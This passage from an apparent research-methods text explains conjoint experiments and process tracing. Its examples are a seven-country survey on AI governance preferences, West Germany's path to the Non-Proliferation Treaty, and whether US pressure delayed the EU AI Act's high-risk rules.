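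The average depends on how often each combination appears. If only a quarter of the proposals included a chip deal, and the law's effect stayed at 10 points without the deal and 20 points with it, the law's average effect would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 points. A study that reports only the average also leaves out the 10-point interaction, so a trade negotiator would want to see the whole table.

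### What people in seven countries want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether the objective was people's safety or technological innovation, whether government or technology companies made the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

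Giving a proposal a safety objective rather than an innovation objective made respondents 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose it. This figure includes the roughly 43 percent of pairs in which both proposals had the same objective. When one proposal had a safety objective and the other an innovation objective, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time.

The next table shows the average effect of each attribute in percentage points. Asterisks mark estimates that are not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

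| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of companies | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

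The overall safety effect is close to a simple average of seven very different results, because each country supplied about 2,000 respondents. If countries were weighted by population, India and China would make the figure much lower. India's estimate is imprecise partly because the sample included few people with little education, and the weights meant to correct for this counted some respondents 17 times as heavily as the average one. Without the weights, the preference for safety in India and China becomes statistically significant.

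An average effect doesn't show what most people prefer. Suppose 40 percent of people always choose the safety proposal, and the other 60 percent choose the innovation proposal 55 percent of the time. The safety proposal will win 67 percent of the comparisons, although most people lean slightly towards innovation.

The attributes hardly interacted. Combining safety with government control added 1.3 points beyond their separate effects, which could easily be chance. This result does not show how people would react to a chip deal, because Lundgren and Tallberg included no trade or alliance terms. A follow-up study could add them, but respondents might then infer things that a proposal does not state. Someone who sees "chip deal with the United States" may assume that the safety law is weak, and the estimated effect of the deal would include the effect of that assumption.

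### The comparison with climate agreements

*Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports an earlier conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bechtel and Scheve varied an agreement's cost, who paid it, how many countries took part, and enforcement. People preferred agreements that cost less, shared costs fairly and included more countries. They also preferred a small penalty for countries that missed their targets to no penalty. In the United States, a set of design changes raised support from 29 to 47 percent.

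This design is closer to a real package because respondents learn what they would pay and what would happen to a country that broke its promise. Respondents in the AI study had to choose between safety and innovation without being told how much a safety rule might slow growth or raise prices. Their preference for safety could weaken if a proposal specified those effects.

In the climate study, people in all four countries responded similarly to the design. The AI results look far more varied, but the three countries in both studies have safety effects between 17 and 22 points. Most of the variation comes from countries the climate study did not cover.

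Neither experiment measures what the policies would do. People may like a law even if it changes nothing, and may dislike one that prevents accidents. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to secure compliance and last. Public support would then affect safety indirectly, but their survey doesn't test this. Public support also doesn't guarantee that a government will act. American respondents clearly favoured safety, while the federal government has emphasised innovation.

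### Process tracing

In *process tracing*, researchers search a single case for the evidence that each possible explanation predicts. They then judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

An analyst who suspects that Norland passed its law to get the chip deal would first check whether the ally asked for a law before Norland's cabinet backed the bill. A request made afterwards would seriously weaken the explanation, while an earlier one would support it only slightly, since allies ask for many things. Researchers call this a *hoop test* because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to stay in contention.

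A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true, such as a cabinet minute recording that the government agreed to the bill in exchange for chips. Finding such a minute would come close to proving the explanation, but its absence would be only weak evidence against it, because ministers rarely record such deals.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this reasoning:

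new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The table applies the rule to an analyst who initially gives the explanation a 50 percent chance. The first two columns of percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the deal caused the law | Chance if it did not | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
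|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally's request came before cabinet support | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Minute calling the law the price of the chips | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The percentages in a real case would be judgements that critics could dispute. The rule also assumes that the analyst has looked in the right places, so failing to find a meeting minute is even weaker evidence if the archive is closed.

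### Why West Germany gave up the bomb

West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons on its own soil in 1954, but its leaders remained interested in having them. In July 1956 a newspaper reported that the American military might cut its army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer feared that American troops would leave Europe, and the next year his government began a secret weapons project with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in November 1969.

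Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection alone was not enough to stop West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally that depends on a stronger power can never be certain the protection will last, so it has a reason to want its own weapons. The protector must therefore threaten to withdraw its support if the ally pursues them and promise to keep it if the ally complies. On this account, alliance terms caused West Germany to accept the rule against acquiring nuclear weapons.

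Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing and notes that it helps explain why 12 of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But he thinks the account is unclear about what kind of promise an ally needs. West Germany had American troops and nuclear weapons on its territory, yet it showed renewed interest in having its own nuclear weapons when the United States dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force.

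In a rival explanation, fear of abandonment still made West Germany want nuclear weapons, but domestic politics mattered more than American threats in ending its resistance to the treaty. The two explanations make different predictions about 1968 and 1969.

The best evidence of a threat is an American record of a meeting in February 1968. President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, that a West German bomb would tear the alliance apart and might lead to West Germany's destruction. The record is strong evidence of American pressure because it would be much less likely to exist if nobody had made a threat, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed the decision.

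If the American threat changed West German policy, it should at least have reached the people who decided that policy. Barzel's written summary for Kiesinger apparently left it out. Barzel could have passed it on in conversation, and other American officials had their own contacts in Bonn, so the omission weakens the argument but does not refute it. Kiesinger's objections to the treaty had also softened during 1967, before the meeting. American pressure could explain this, but he may equally have dropped demands that had served their purpose, so the softening does not favor either explanation.

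The timing of the signature favours the domestic explanation. Kiesinger never signed, partly because a minister from an allied party, Franz Josef Strauss, threatened to resign and bring down the government. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the following month. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, whose governments regarded the treaty as a test of his sincerity. If the 1968 threat had been decisive, West Germany would have been less likely to wait for a change of government before signing.

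American bargaining still mattered. Washington and Moscow had agreed to let European inspectors carry out checks in West Germany and to limit the treaty's first term to 25 years, which may have made the treaty acceptable to Brandt's coalition.

Some of the disagreement depends on the choice of outcome. The end of the joint project in 1958 and decades of American protection are central to explaining why West Germany never built a bomb, but Brandt's election better explains why it signed the treaty in 1969. An analyst of AI policy would face the same choice between explaining a country's safety law and explaining its developers' conduct.

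The case also affects how to read statistical studies that include treaty membership and alliance protection as separate variables. If American pressure helped to cause the signature, part of the alliance's effect worked through the treaty. A regression that holds membership constant would leave that part out and understate the alliance's effect. Similarly, if a chip deal had caused an AI law, a regression that holds the law constant would understate the deal's effect.

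### Did American pressure delay the EU's AI rules?

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, and the delay became law the following July. One possible cause is pressure from the US government, which had objected to European digital rules for most of 2025 while negotiating over tariffs.

This explanation passes the hoop test on dates, since the American pressure came before the proposal. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April, American diplomats wrote to the Commission opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The trade framework of 21 August committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though it did not mention the AI Act. Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip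 exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times quoted a senior European official confirming that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act.

That last report comes closest to proof, but officials can discuss a change with a foreign government without making it for that government's sake. A negotiating paper in which officials offered the delay in exchange for lower tariffs or easier access to chips would be much stronger evidence.

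Europe also had many reasons of its own for a delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In June 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause to the high-risk rules.

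The Commission's choice of which rules to postpone is more informative than the dates. The diplomats' letter concerned general-purpose models, whose largest developers are mostly American. The duties for those models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. It instead delayed the high-risk rules, which depended on the missing standards and affected many European companies. The original proposal tied the start of these rules to the Commission's confirmation that standards and other support were available. This pattern is more likely if domestic problems drove the delay than if pressure from Washington did, although American companies also sell high-risk systems and gained from the postponement.

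The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* presents the Omnibus as part of a wider turn in Europe from new regulation to economic growth. It also connects the proposal with "digital sovereignty", the wish to depend less on American technology. It gives little evidence for either link. If the second holds, Washington's behaviour might have contributed to the delay because Europeans wanted to help their own AI companies compete with American ones, not because they gave in to a demand. A finding that "the United States influenced the delay" would not distinguish between these explanations.

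The most useful missing evidence concerns the months from July to November 2025. In early July a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but by November the Commission was proposing one. The trade framework and Trump's threat came between those dates, but so did Draghi's speech and further delays to the standards. Internal drafts from those months could show when the postponement first appeared and what reasons officials gave for it.

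The possible effects of later American pressure are easier to identify. On 24 November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that Europe should change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. His demand can't have caused a proposal published five days earlier, but it could still have influenced the European Parliament and national governments, which had yet to approve the proposal.

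The late standards and the companies' objections would probably have caused some delay even without American pressure. It is unknown whether that pressure made the delay longer or easier to pass. If Europe delayed the rules partly to protect its trade deal, the delay and the deal are part of the same package, and it would be a mistake to treat the postponement as a natural experiment in which the trade terms played no part.

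### What a case can add to a statistical comparison

Companies often react to a policy before it takes effect, so researchers running a statistical study need to know when companies first expected it. From June 2025, makers of high-risk systems had reason to hope for a delay, and from November they had much better reason, months before the delay became law. Budget requests, job advertisements and interviews with compliance staff could show when companies changed their plans. The same sources could show when chip buyers first expected a trade deal.

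Case evidence can also explain why a country has only part of a package. Britain is the main candidate for comparison with South Korea because it has trade and security terms but no AI safety law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a planned AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration. If that is right, Britain's closeness to Washington helps explain why it has the terms and why it lacks the law, and may also affect how its developers behave. The comparison would be stronger if a bill had failed for a nearly accidental reason, such as parliament running out of time.

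The examples so far concern the causes of a policy, but process tracing can also examine its effects. If a developer postponed a model's release after a safety law took effect, internal messages might show whether its lawyers had asked for more tests or its chips had arrived late. Companies seldom publish such messages, but lawsuits sometimes force them to. California's case against OpenAI could make some public.
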